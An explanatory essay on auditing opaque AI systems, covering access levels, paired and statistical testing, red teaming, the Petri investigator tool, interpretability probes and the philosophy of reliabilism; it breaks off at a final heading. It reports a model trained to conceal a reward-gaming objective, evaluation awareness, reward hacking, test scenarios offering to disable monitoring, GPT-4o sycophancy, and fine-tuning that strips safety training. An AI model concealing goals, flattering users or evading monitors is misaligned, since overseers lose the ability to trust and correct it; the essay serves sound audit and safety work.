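# Auditing opaque AI systems by their behaviour: when outcome testing can replace step-by-step verification

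## What an audit of an opaque AI system can check

An audit of an AI system is a structured check, by someone other than its builder, of whether the system meets a stated standard. The standard may be an error rate that a hospital will accept, a law against discrimination in hiring, or the developer's own safety promise. An accountant auditing a company can trace a figure in the annual report to a ledger and then to an invoice. An auditor of a large AI system usually can't do this because the system is opaque, meaning that no person can review every step from input to output, even with access to all of them. (The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a more exact definition.) Most audits therefore rely on outcome testing, which means judging the system by measured results such as errors, harms or differences between groups. How far these results can replace a check of the steps depends on what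 the auditor wants to claim.

### Why nobody can read a neural network like a program

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that people wrote. If payroll software underpays the night shift, a programmer can look for the mistake in the line that computes overtime. A neural network's source code mostly describes how to multiply and add very long lists of numbers, and it can look much the same for a network that produces poems and one that grades X-rays. The two networks differ in their weights, which are numbers that nobody chose. A training procedure adjusts them bit by bit to improve the outputs on a large set of examples. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers need to design only this training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

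Someone with a full copy of an AI system's weights can observe every multiplication and still not understand how the system works. Part of the difficulty is the number of computations. The AI developer Anthropic reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its language model Claude performs billions of them for each word it produces. Nothing in the network labels what each part does, either. Early researchers hoped that each neuron, the smallest unit of a network, would represent one thing, but as Sharkey and colleagues recount, single neurons turned out to respond to several kinds of feature, and larger components have the same problem.

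Networks can also learn strange methods. One small network learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces (9 plus 5 makes 2), using a Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards. Some image models rely more on the texture of an elephant's hide than on its shape, or identify a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. An auditor should probably worry more about the fish, because outcome tests won't expose the problem if every fish in the test photos is held by an angler.

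Researchers can interpret some of a model's internal computation. Anthropic traced parts of it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, but the method captured only a fraction of the total even on short prompts, and a person needed several hours to understand what it traced for a prompt of a few dozen words. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of this research, describes work on toy models and small fragments of larger ones. Both accounts date from 2025 and the tools may have improved since, but researchers were then very far from interpreting a whole model.

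### Audits and developers' own evaluations

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit can include both. Developers also test their own systems, often at length, but an audit requires an outsider to do the work and compare the results with a standard. A hospital testing a system it bought from a vendor counts as an outsider, but the vendor running the same test does not.

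Usage is looser than this. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) applies the term "internal audit" to checks by an organisation's own audit team, and adds that outside stakeholders and the public do not see such checks as credible and independent. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors because developers have blind spots about their own products and because launch dates can pressure a safety team to narrow its scope or sign off early. Outside auditors have no stake in the launch, but they often have too little access to assess the risk.

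*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of how the components of AI systems fit together and found that most had no external, independent auditor. Self-assessment is also more common in regulation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 for assessment by an independent third party, with some providing for both. So a statement that a system "passed an audit" may mean anything from the developer completing its own checklist to outsiders examining the system for months.

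### Three things that people call "internal steps"

Step-by-step verification means checking each stage that produced a result, as well as the result itself. People who ask for it may mean quite different stages.

Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the approximate sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. An auditor who checked the model's explanation would therefore be checking a valid method of addition that the network did not use.

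The computation in the network is separate from the reasoning that a model writes out. Many recent language models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning produced before the answer rather than an explanation requested afterwards. Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information in the question reaches the answer through the written reasoning, and unfaithful when the information bypasses it. The evidence on how often each happens is mixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models that relied on a hint in the question mentioned the hint less than 20 percent of the time, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs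 it to reach the answer.

An audit can also check the record of how people built the system, including the training data, code, design documents and internal test results. For a large company, the record also includes incident reports and the minutes of meetings where someone approved a release. This record can explain a fault even when nobody has traced it in the network. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind its ChatGPT service, flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early diagnosis based on the training set-up. The company had added a reward that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

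### Three ways of judging behaviour as a whole

An auditor can check a system's outputs without examining its steps by comparing them with ground truth, the independently established correct answer. For a system that looks for tumours on scans, later biopsies can supply the ground truth. It is harder to get when the system's decision prevents anyone from learning the correct answer. If a hiring system rejects an applicant, the employer never finds out how well that person would have done the job.

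An auditor can check whether results differ between groups, such as men and women or younger and older patients. Some comparisons need ground truth, such as whether the system misses more tumours in one group. But an auditor can compute the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, without knowing who deserved to be selected. If a screening tool passes 40 percent of male applicants and 30 percent of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.75, though this number alone does not establish why the rates differ.

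In a plausibility check, a competent reviewer judges whether an output as a whole fits what they already know. This is the least formal of these methods, and in the GPT-4o episode it conflicted with measured results. Before the release, OpenAI's scored tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spent time with the model to get a feel for it, reported that its behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI relied on the measured results and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days and later called the launch the wrong decision.

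The testers' unease is limited evidence in favour of plausibility checks. They had worried about tone and style but had not named flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so the failure was in a particular set of measurements, and users' approval was never ground truth about whether the answers were good for them. This is also a single case, which became public because it went wrong. We don't know how often expert testers have felt uneasy about a model that then caused no trouble.

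### What the auditor gets to see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort audits by the access that the auditor has.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and see outputs, and nothing else | Behaviour |
| Grey-box | Also see limited internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | Behaviour and fragments of the computation |
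| White-box | Also inspect and modify the weights and internal activity, including by further training | The computation in the network |
| Outside-the-box | See data, code, documents, deployment details and internal test results | The record of how people built and used the system |

Outside-the-box access is independent of white-box access. An auditor can have the complete training records and no way to run the model, or the reverse. Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights, which partly addresses developers' fear of leaks.

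Definitions of the access levels vary. Brundage and colleagues' glossary includes training data in white-box access and the chain of thought in grey-box access. Casper's classification is more useful for deciding what access a given claim requires, because it separates the model from information about how it was developed. The chain of thought is hard to place in either scheme, since some products show it to every user and others withhold it.

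Developers decide who gets access to a system and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Brundage and colleagues describe black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Whether this matters is disputed. In its 2021 comments on a draft of the European Union's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The two are not addressing quite the same question, though, because Google was writing about source code, which reveals little of a neural network's behaviour, and about performance, which is only one of the things an audit may have to establish.

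### Four claims an audit may have to support

The most familiar claim is that a system performs well on average. For example, a vendor might promise a hospital that its system for flagging pneumonia on chest X-rays will give the right answer on 95 percent of them. This promise is about the overall rate of correct answers, so it allows for some errors.

Equal treatment of groups needs a separate check, because an average can hide differences between them. The same 95 percent could consist of 97 percent for nine-tenths of the patients and 77 percent for the remaining tenth. An employer whose software ranks job applications might have to show that it passes men and women at similar rates, or that it gives two applications the same score when only the name differs. A system can meet one of these standards and fail the other, so the auditor has to say which one applies.

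Whether a system avoids rare serious failures depends on how it handles individual cases. Suppose an insurer's system decides 100,000 claims a year and refuses urgent treatment to ten people who are entitled to it, because of an unusual combination of codes on the form. Those ten refusals lower the system's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to notice in an average. They would not show up in a comparison of groups either if the ten people had nothing else in common.

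A hidden objective is an aim that a system has acquired in training and that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal. The question of whether a system has one comes up mainly at AI developers. In one experiment, researchers trained a variant of Claude to secretly seek high scores from the automated scoring models used in training by exploiting their known biases. Anthropic reports that the model tended not to disclose this goal when asked directly, but that examining its internal activity revealed signs of it. Because the researchers planted the objective, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces one by accident.

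### Why a fault is easier to find than to rule out

One wrongful refusal proves that the insurer's system can refuse wrongly, but an auditor would need to cover every form that anyone might submit to prove that it never does. Covering every input is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> possible sequences of 20 words. Most are gibberish, but users and attackers do send gibberish, and some of it makes models misbehave.

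Casper and colleagues write that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system "without additional assumptions". For claims about rates, a fairly ordinary assumption helps a great deal. If the X-rays in the test are a random sample of those the hospital will see, the test supports an estimate for the rest, as a poll does for an electorate. The same holds for each group that is large enough in the sample. A single misread X-ray does not refute a promise of 95 percent accuracy, so the auditor has to count errors both to find a fault and to rule one out, and the asymmetry between the two mostly disappears.

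The other two claims need stronger assumptions. A test for rare failures has to include the rare trigger, or the auditor needs a reason to think that no trigger exists. A test for a hidden objective has to assume that the system behaves the same way when tested as it does in use. That may be false if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested. Developers can also undermine the assumption. Casper and colleagues warn that a company that knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

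An auditor with more access to a system can gather different kinds of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a worry that a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect conversations in which the chatbot does not do this. With white-box access, the auditor can try to detect the user's politics in the network's internal activity, and if that proves impossible, the model probably lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers. This evidence is stronger, but it still rests on a failure to find something that a better method might have found. Company records raise the same difficulty, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. An auditor who has read every document a company supplied still needs some reason to believe that the company left out nothing material.

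## Audit methods for large models and the access each needs

An auditor would choose methods to suit the claim being tested, but can use only those the developer's terms of access allow. Casper and colleagues sorted common techniques by the access they need. Their list leaves out the study of past decisions and monitoring after release, and it does not match techniques to claims. The comparison below fills these gaps.

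| Method | Access | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | Black-box, plus correct answers | Good average performance; similar error rates across groups |
| Paired test | Black-box | Equal treatment of inputs that differ in one feature |
| Red teaming | Black-box | A serious failure exists |
| Automated investigator agent | Black-box, with control of the model's standing instructions and tools | A kind of misconduct exists; one model shows more of it than another in the same scenarios |
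| Analysis of past decisions | Outside-the-box (decision logs and later outcomes) | Average performance and group differences in real use |
| Monitoring after release | Outside-the-box (usage logs, complaints); black-box for repeated tests | Performance has held up; a rare failure has occurred |
| Gradient-guided search | White-box | A rare failure exists; some evidence of absence if a strong search finds nothing |
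| Fine-tuning | White-box, or a service for further training | A dormant ability exists |
| Probe | White-box | The model holds certain information, such as a person's sex |
| Sparse autoencoder and steering | White-box | A certain concept affects the output; signs of a hidden objective |
| Review of training data | Outside-the-box | Likely causes of a fault; test answers leaked into training |
| Review of code and documents | Outside-the-box | What the developer built, and why |
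| Review of internal test results | Outside-the-box | What the developer knew, and what nobody tested |

Auditors can run all the white-box methods with de facto white-box access, which they get through an interface. No method in the table can by itself rule out rare serious failures or a hidden objective.

### Fixed tests and paired tests

A held-out test set is a collection of inputs and correct answers that the developer kept out of training. The auditor runs the system on every input, checks each output against the correct answer, and reports the share that were right, both overall and for each group identified in the data.

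A good score can mislead if the test cases differ from the cases the system handles later. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), a paper on outside testing of general-purpose AI, lists a separate check for this, in which the auditor tests the system on data from another domain or with altered characteristics. A score can also mislead if the training data contained copies of the test questions, because the model may have memorised the answers. An auditor with only black-box access can rarely rule this out.

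In a paired test, the auditor sends two inputs that differ in one feature and compares the outputs. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for shopping assistants, in which the tester makes the same request twice, with one stated characteristic of the user changed the second time, and compares the recommendations. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer, because the claim being tested is only that the two users get the same treatment.

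Paired tests often miss proxy variables, which are inputs that carry information about a protected trait. If an auditor changes only the name on a job application, the applicant's school and postcode stay the same, and a system that relies on those can still pass. Language models are also harder to test this way because their answers vary even when the input does not.

### Telling a real change from random variation

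A language model picks each piece of text at random from the likely ones, so two answers to the same question usually differ. If an auditor changes one detail about a patient, sends each version to the model once and gets different advice, the change in detail may not be the cause. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, present a test for this situation that needs only black-box access and no correct answers to compare against.

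One of their prompts describes John, a 70-year-old smoker with a family history of heart disease, and asks what the British NICE guidelines recommend for him. In one version his body mass index is 30, and in another it is 29. An auditor who wanted to know whether that one point changes the advice could proceed like this (the sample sizes are only for illustration):

1. Collect 20 answers to the original prompt and 20 to the altered one.
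2. Turn each answer into a long list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. This matters because "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" differ as text but not as advice.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of pairs of answers. This is the cosine of the angle between their two lists, and it equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The 20 original answers form 190 pairs with each other, whose similarities make up a collection P₀. Pairing every original answer with every altered one gives 400 more similarities, P₁.
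4. Measure how far P₁ is from P₀. If the change has no effect, an original answer should resemble the altered answers about as much as it resembles the other originals.
5. Put all 40 answers in one pool, pick 20 at random to count as "original", and repeat steps 3 and 4. Do this 999 times.

For the distance in step 4, Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P₀, P₁) = ½ D(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ D(P₁ ‖ M), where M = ½ (P₀ + P₁)

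Here M is the average of the two distributions, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The result is zero when P₀ and P₁ are identical and has a fixed maximum. It also serves as the effect size, the estimate of how much the answers shifted.

The 999 distances from the shuffled answers approximate the null distribution, the distances that chance alone would produce if the change had no effect. If c of them are at least as large as the real distance, the p-value is (1 + c) / (1 + 999). With c = 9, the p-value is 0.01, so a distance at least this large would turn up about one time in a hundred if John's body mass index made no difference. This is not the same as a one percent probability that it made no difference. The auditor has to shuffle the answers and not the similarity scores, because each answer contributes to many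 scores, so the scores are not independent. Shuffling also saves money because it reuses the same 40 answers and needs no new calls to the model.

Rauba and colleagues tried the test by putting an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles not to change the answers and four other roles, including a comedian and a child, to change them. For the two larger models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, no medical role had a significant effect (p below 0.05), while the other roles did in five of eight cases. They conclude that smaller models are less robust, but the results for individual models are mixed. Gemma-2-9B's answers changed significantly with three medical roles and none of the others, but Llama-3.1-8B, also a small model, fitted the expected pattern at least as well as GPT-4. Across nine models and eight roles, 18 of the 72 tests were significant,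 whereas chance alone would probably produce three or four. Chance therefore doesn't explain all the significant results, but it could explain any one of them. The paper's remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests.

Whether an effect counts as significant also depends on the auditor's choice of embedding model and distance measure. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with the embedding model that Rauba and colleagues mostly used, but all four did with each of three alternatives, and also when the energy distance replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The order of the effects varied less, and under all three alternative embeddings the comedian and the child shifted the answers far more than any medical role did. An auditor should probably give more weight to the size of effects than to whether they are significant, and should fix the embedding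 model and distance measure before seeing any results.

A nonsignificant result means only that this measure detected no shift in meaning. When the prompts reached 800 tokens (word fragments), even the comedian no longer had a detectable effect. A significant result can also be trivial. The sample answers mention John by name, so an auditor who changed him to Mary might detect little more than the new name and pronouns. To support a claim about equal treatment, the auditor would need to blank out names and pronouns before comparing the answers, then ask a clinician whether the advice to Mary was any worse.

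A model that gave every patient identical advice would pass every paired test. Rauba and colleagues guard against this in a second experiment by including changes that should matter, such as a diabetes diagnosis that moves the patient to a different risk level. They count how often each model responds to these changes and how often it responds to changes that shouldn't matter. Phi-3 did best when the user would accept a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and Mistral-7B did best at 5 percent.

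### Red teaming, and how much of it to automate

In red teaming, people act as attackers and try to get harmful outputs from a system. They might claim to be a doctor, build a false premise into a question, or start with a harmless request and relax the limits over several messages. Red teaming needs only black-box access, and one success proves that the failure exists.

Red teamers find only what they think to look for, and their success rate depends on their skill as well as on the system. Park and colleagues asked 71 students to find failures in the same shopping assistant, for 12 minutes without help and for 12 minutes with AI assistance, in an order that varied between students. The average success rate per student was 4.0 percent without help and 14.2 percent with it. Almost half the students (35) found nothing in either session. An auditor who reports that only 4 percent of attacks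 succeeded therefore tells readers little about how safe a product is unless the report also describes the attackers.

The study was mainly about how to divide auditing work between people and programs. Park and colleagues sorted the tasks into three categories. A program does automated tasks, such as grouping the reports by type of failure, without item-by-item review. In augmented tasks, a program proposes and a person decides. The program suggests attacks, flags possible failures and drafts the report, and the auditor accepts, edits or rejects each of these. People do reserved tasks without AI help. They read the system's replies during an attack, decide where to take the conversation, and decide which findings matter.

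The help with attacks seems useful. With it, students tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5, though the unassisted students as a group had already tried every kind at least once. Some said the suggestions narrowed their thinking and that they began to write in the same style.

The results for judging and reporting are more worrying. The program that looked for failures flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, while the study counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful. Students had the final decision in both judging and reporting, but they recorded the same type of failure as the program for 264 of the 275 flagged exchanges and submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. They were working in a classroom with a 12-minute limit, and professional auditors who sign their reports might be more careful. The helper programs and the shopping assistant also all ran on versions of Google's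 Gemini 2.5, so they may have shared blind spots.

Four industry practitioners later reviewed the audit records. They wanted to know which areas the audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix. They also wanted to evaluate the auditing programs themselves for faults.

### Petri, an automated investigator

Some tools automate nearly the whole search. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a free tool, the Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, in which one AI model investigates another. A researcher starts by writing a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario in ordinary English. In the running example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, part of the tool's current documentation, the investigating model plays a user near the start of a manic episode to see whether the other model will support destructive plans.

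The investigating model, called the auditor, invents the details of the scenario, including any files and simulated tools, and converses with the model under test, called the target. In a more elaborate seed, the auditor poses as a hospital administrator and gives the target some patient files, including a memo revealing that the hospital shuts down AI systems that favour expensive treatments. The target also has access to a settings file where it could switch off the hospital's monitoring. The auditor adapts to each reply, and if the target refuses something, it can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. A third model, the judge, then quotes passages from the transcript and scores it on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user or self-preservation. Researchers read the transcripts that look worst.

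Petri needs only black-box access, but the auditor must be able to set the target's system prompt (its standing instructions) and its tools, which ordinary chatbot users cannot do. In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each target. There was slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family.

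The tool can show that a model will deceive a user in some situation, and it can compare models on the same situations, but it can't estimate how often a model deceives users in ordinary use. Anthropic warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms because they depend on which seeds someone chose to write. The auditor can also spoil a test by giving the target a hint. In scenarios meant to show whether a target would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities ought to know. Some targets reported companies for harmless acts presented as wrongdoing, such as putting sugar in candy, and Anthropic concludes that the models were partly responding to narrative patterns.

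Evaluation awareness is a deeper problem. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that checks the auditor's messages for realism and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. It also rewrote the existing seeds and added 70 new ones. On Claude models, the filter and the rewriting together cut the rate of evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3 percent. This figure covers only cases where the model said in its reasoning that it was in a test, and Anthropic had no firm evidence about unstated awareness. The changes also made the opportunities for misconduct less obvious, and some models missed them. Several models scored lower for drastic unrequested actions, but part of that drop may be due to missed opportunities.

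Anthropic has since released a third version and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes an add-on called Bloom that generates scenarios from a description of a single behaviour. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes another add-on, which tests models inside real coding products such as Claude Code, with the real system prompt and tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its own tool on top of Petri to simulate realistic deployment, and checked whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research.

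Realistic tests require more access. In an experiment on reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, Anthropic researchers gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The audits' average "realism win rate" rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but the rate of hacking did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that less realistic tests can give similar results, and it covers only reward hacking. An outside auditor would need the same kinds of deployment details, which many developers keep private.

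### Past decisions and monitoring after release

Some audits don't require running the system. If an insurer's system has already decided 100,000 claims, an auditor can use the log of those decisions to compare refusal rates between groups and look for nearly identical claims that had different outcomes. Successful appeals, where they exist, can stand in for ground truth. Such an audit requires outside-the-box access to the records. Unlike a test set, the log contains real cases in the proportions in which they arrive, so it can support conclusions about average performance and group differences in use.

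The gaps in such a log are rarely random. People who know their rights may appeal more often, so wrongful refusals that other people don't appeal look like correct decisions. The insurer may not record ethnicity. Staff may have overridden some of the system's decisions, and the vendor may have replaced the model halfway through the year, so the log may mix decisions made by staff and by different models. It also has no data on kinds of claim the insurer has not yet received.

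Monitoring after release extends outcome testing to new cases. The operator records outputs, complaints, corrections by staff and later outcomes, and investigates when a rate crosses a limit set in advance. With enough users, even a one-in-a-million failure will happen, so monitoring is one of the few ways to learn about failures that nobody imagined. However, it reveals a failure only after someone has been harmed and the failure has been noticed, and a patient who gets plausible but wrong advice may never complain.

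An auditor with black-box access can do a limited form of monitoring by sending the same prompts every month. The test by Rauba and colleagues suits this because it works equally well when the prompt stays fixed and the model changes. They used it to compare several models' answers with those of GPT-4, and the answers of only two differed significantly. A hospital could use it to find out whether a vendor had quietly updated its product, but would then have to work out whether the change was an improvement.

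### Searching and reading the model from inside

With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures much more efficiently than by trial and error. For example, an auditor might try to alter a scan so that an AI system misses a tumour in it. The auditor computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the system's score for "healthy". The auditor then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats the process. The final image may look unchanged to a radiologist.

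Text is harder to attack because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. Some methods use the gradient to shortlist replacement words and then test them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that human red teamers would be unlikely to think of. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed this way on openly available models. Auditors can also alter a model's internal activity directly, but this may create a state that no real input would produce. If a strong search finds no failures, that is some evidence that they are rare, though how much depends on the quality of the search.

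Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small set of examples. Developers train models to refuse some requests, but a model that refuses may still be able to do the task. To check, the auditor fine-tunes a copy on examples in which the model complies, and tests the ability again. In work that Casper and colleagues cite, a few harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training of large language models. The method matters most for a model that someone could steal, download or legally fine-tune through the developer's service.

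Auditors can have difficulty telling whether fine-tuning uncovered an ability or taught it. Fine-tuning a weaker model on the same examples may help, since an ability that both models acquire probably came from the examples. Auditors can also miss an ability because the training settings were poor. Developers may spend weeks or months finding good settings, so auditors benefit from seeing them.

A probe is a small classifier that the auditor trains on a model's internal activity. For a hiring model, the auditor could feed in applications without names, record the activity at one stage of the network, and train the probe to predict each applicant's sex from it. If the probe predicts well on new applications, the model holds that information, perhaps inferred from hobbies or attendance at a women's college, but might not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the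 Inside*, a survey of such methods, caution researchers to think carefully about what the presence of information proves. Tlaie and Farrell describe a follow-up called concept erasure, in which the evaluator removes the information from the internal activity and checks whether the decisions change. A probe that fails may have been too crude to find the information.

An auditor has to choose in advance what a probe should look for, but a sparse autoencoder can reveal concepts that nobody had in mind. It is a second network, trained to represent the audited model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Because so few are active at once, people can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. The method has worked on at least one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. If a feature that seems to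 concern getting high scores from a scoring program were active during ordinary conversations, an auditor looking for a hidden objective would want to know why.

The names are guesses, however, and the features themselves can be unreliable. Barez and colleagues list some that never activate, some that duplicate others, and some that change when someone retrains the autoencoder from a different random start. An auditor can check a name by steering, which means adding the feature's pattern to the model's activity while it writes and observing the effect. If strengthening a supposed "flattery" feature makes the answers more flattering, the name is probably about right. The feature still may not cause flattery in normal use, where it may never be so strong. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods of this kind are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural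 tests don't address well.

### Reviewing how people built the system

The training data can help explain where a fault came from. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content earlier users had overlooked. An auditor can also search the data for copies of test questions, or for examples an attacker planted to create a hidden trigger. The datasets are too large for anyone to read, so auditors rely on automated searches and samples, which can miss things. The auditor still has to test the model, because finding harmful material in the data doesn't prove that the model learned from it.

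Code and documents can reveal parts of a system that black-box testing can't distinguish. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because its model was trained well, or because a separate filter blocked the request before it reached a model that would have complied. The two look the same from outside, but the second will comply if someone gets around the filter. Documents can also point to likely problems. If they show that the people whose ratings shaped a model all came from a narrow group, the auditor knows to test for that group's biases. The usual weakness of documents is that they describe what the developer meant to build or was willing to write down, which may differ from the actual system.

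A developer's internal test results let an auditor concentrate on what the developer did not test, and they record how the developer responded to bad results. But the developer chose those tests and decided which results to hand over. An auditor with black-box access to the same version of the model can rerun a sample of the tests. If the results match, the remaining ones become more credible, provided the developer could not predict which tests the auditor would pick.

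## Whether a good record can justify trust without seeing the steps

A hospital may know that its X-ray system gave the right answer on 95 percent of test cases without knowing how the system reached them. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such a record is a good enough reason to believe the next answer. Their debate began with computer simulations and has since moved to machine learning.

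### Epistemic opacity

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". By this definition, a program may be opaque to the doctor who uses it but not to the engineer who wrote it. Humphreys contrasted opaque processes with mathematical proofs. A mathematician can go through a proof line by line, decide which lines the theorem depends on, and check those. Nobody can do this for a large simulation, which is useful because it carries out more steps than a person could. Humphreys also defined essential opacity, where human limits make it impossible for anyone to know all the relevant elements.

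Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, separate two reasons why someone might not know the steps. The person may lack access to them, perhaps because the machine discards each step too quickly. Or the person may have a record of every step but be unable to survey them, meaning check them all in the time available. Anyone with a copy of a large neural network has access to its steps but can't survey them. A program that only prints "hello world" isn't opaque to someone who understands the processor's circuits, because that person can justify each step.

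Julian Newman argues that opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering, and that a well-designed program with separate modules isn't opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineers also hide details on purpose, so that a programmer can use a module without knowing what happens inside it. Modular design also does little to make neural networks less opaque, because no programmer divides their weights into modules.

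### Computational reliabilism, premise by premise

Opacity leads to a sceptical argument. If people are justified in believing a result only when they can survey the steps behind it, and nobody can survey the steps of a large simulation, then nobody is justified in believing its results. Durán and Formanek accept that the steps can't be surveyed but deny that justification requires it. They call their alternative computational reliabilism, and it can be set out like this:

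1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. This comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Someone who gets 4 by counting two apples and two more is justified, because counting small numbers usually works.
2. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. A single success is not enough. Goldman's example is an espresso machine: a good cup from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.
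3. A computer simulation can be a reliable process, whether or not its user can follow the steps.
4. Anyone who calls a particular simulation reliable must be able to give reasons for thinking so.
5. Those reasons can come from verification and validation, robustness analysis, the past record of the methods, and expert knowledge.

The fourth premise adds to Goldman's theory, which requires only that the process is in fact reliable. That requirement alone doesn't help an auditor, who has to find out whether the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek describe a simulation of neighbourhood segregation that starts from random arrangements of residents. If the random number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results, so the generator needs its own evidence of reliability, and so does any method used to test it. They admit they can't say where this chain ends.

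Verification means checking that the program correctly solves the mathematical model it is based on, and validation means comparing its results with real-world measurements. In robustness analysis, researchers build several different models and look for results they all share. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of a flu-like epidemic, one representing individual Italians and their contacts, the other using population data for cells on a map and travel between them. A result that appears in both is less likely to come from a quirk of either. The past record includes failures as well as successes, since programmers tend to abandon methods that went badly. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic.

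These kinds of evidence don't all work equally well for neural networks. Durán and Formanek rank verification and validation highest because of their mathematical basis, but there are no equations for pneumonia against which to verify a network that flags it. Trust in such a network therefore has to rest mostly on validation. Robustness analysis is also weaker when the models learned from the same data. Ten networks trained on photos in which an angler holds every fish might all agree because they rely on the angler's fingers.

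### Two definitions of a justified belief

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and contrasts two definitions of justification. Under the transparency definition, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown how the algorithm reached it and the person has reasons to think the algorithm actually reached it that way. Under the reliability definition, a person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it using what Durán calls reliability indicators. Some of these concern technical performance, such as error rates. Others concern how well the system incorporates scientific concepts and theories, or whether its outputs survive debate and testing by the relevant community.

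His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. It proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug. A defender of transparency could point to the system's graph of relationships between drugs, genes and diseases, which shows that baricitinib inhibits a protein linked to the virus's entry into cells. A reliabilist would point instead to the quality of the medical data, the success of the search method in other applications, and the scientific debate that followed, in which other researchers warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems.

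The transparency definition is too easy to satisfy. Someone who knows exactly how a system reached a foolish conclusion meets both of its conditions, so by this definition they would be justified in believing the conclusion. Few people who want to inspect AI systems hold this view. They usually want to see the steps so they can reject the output if the steps are bad. Durán's contrast therefore makes transparency look weaker than it is.

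### The classifier of "criminal" faces

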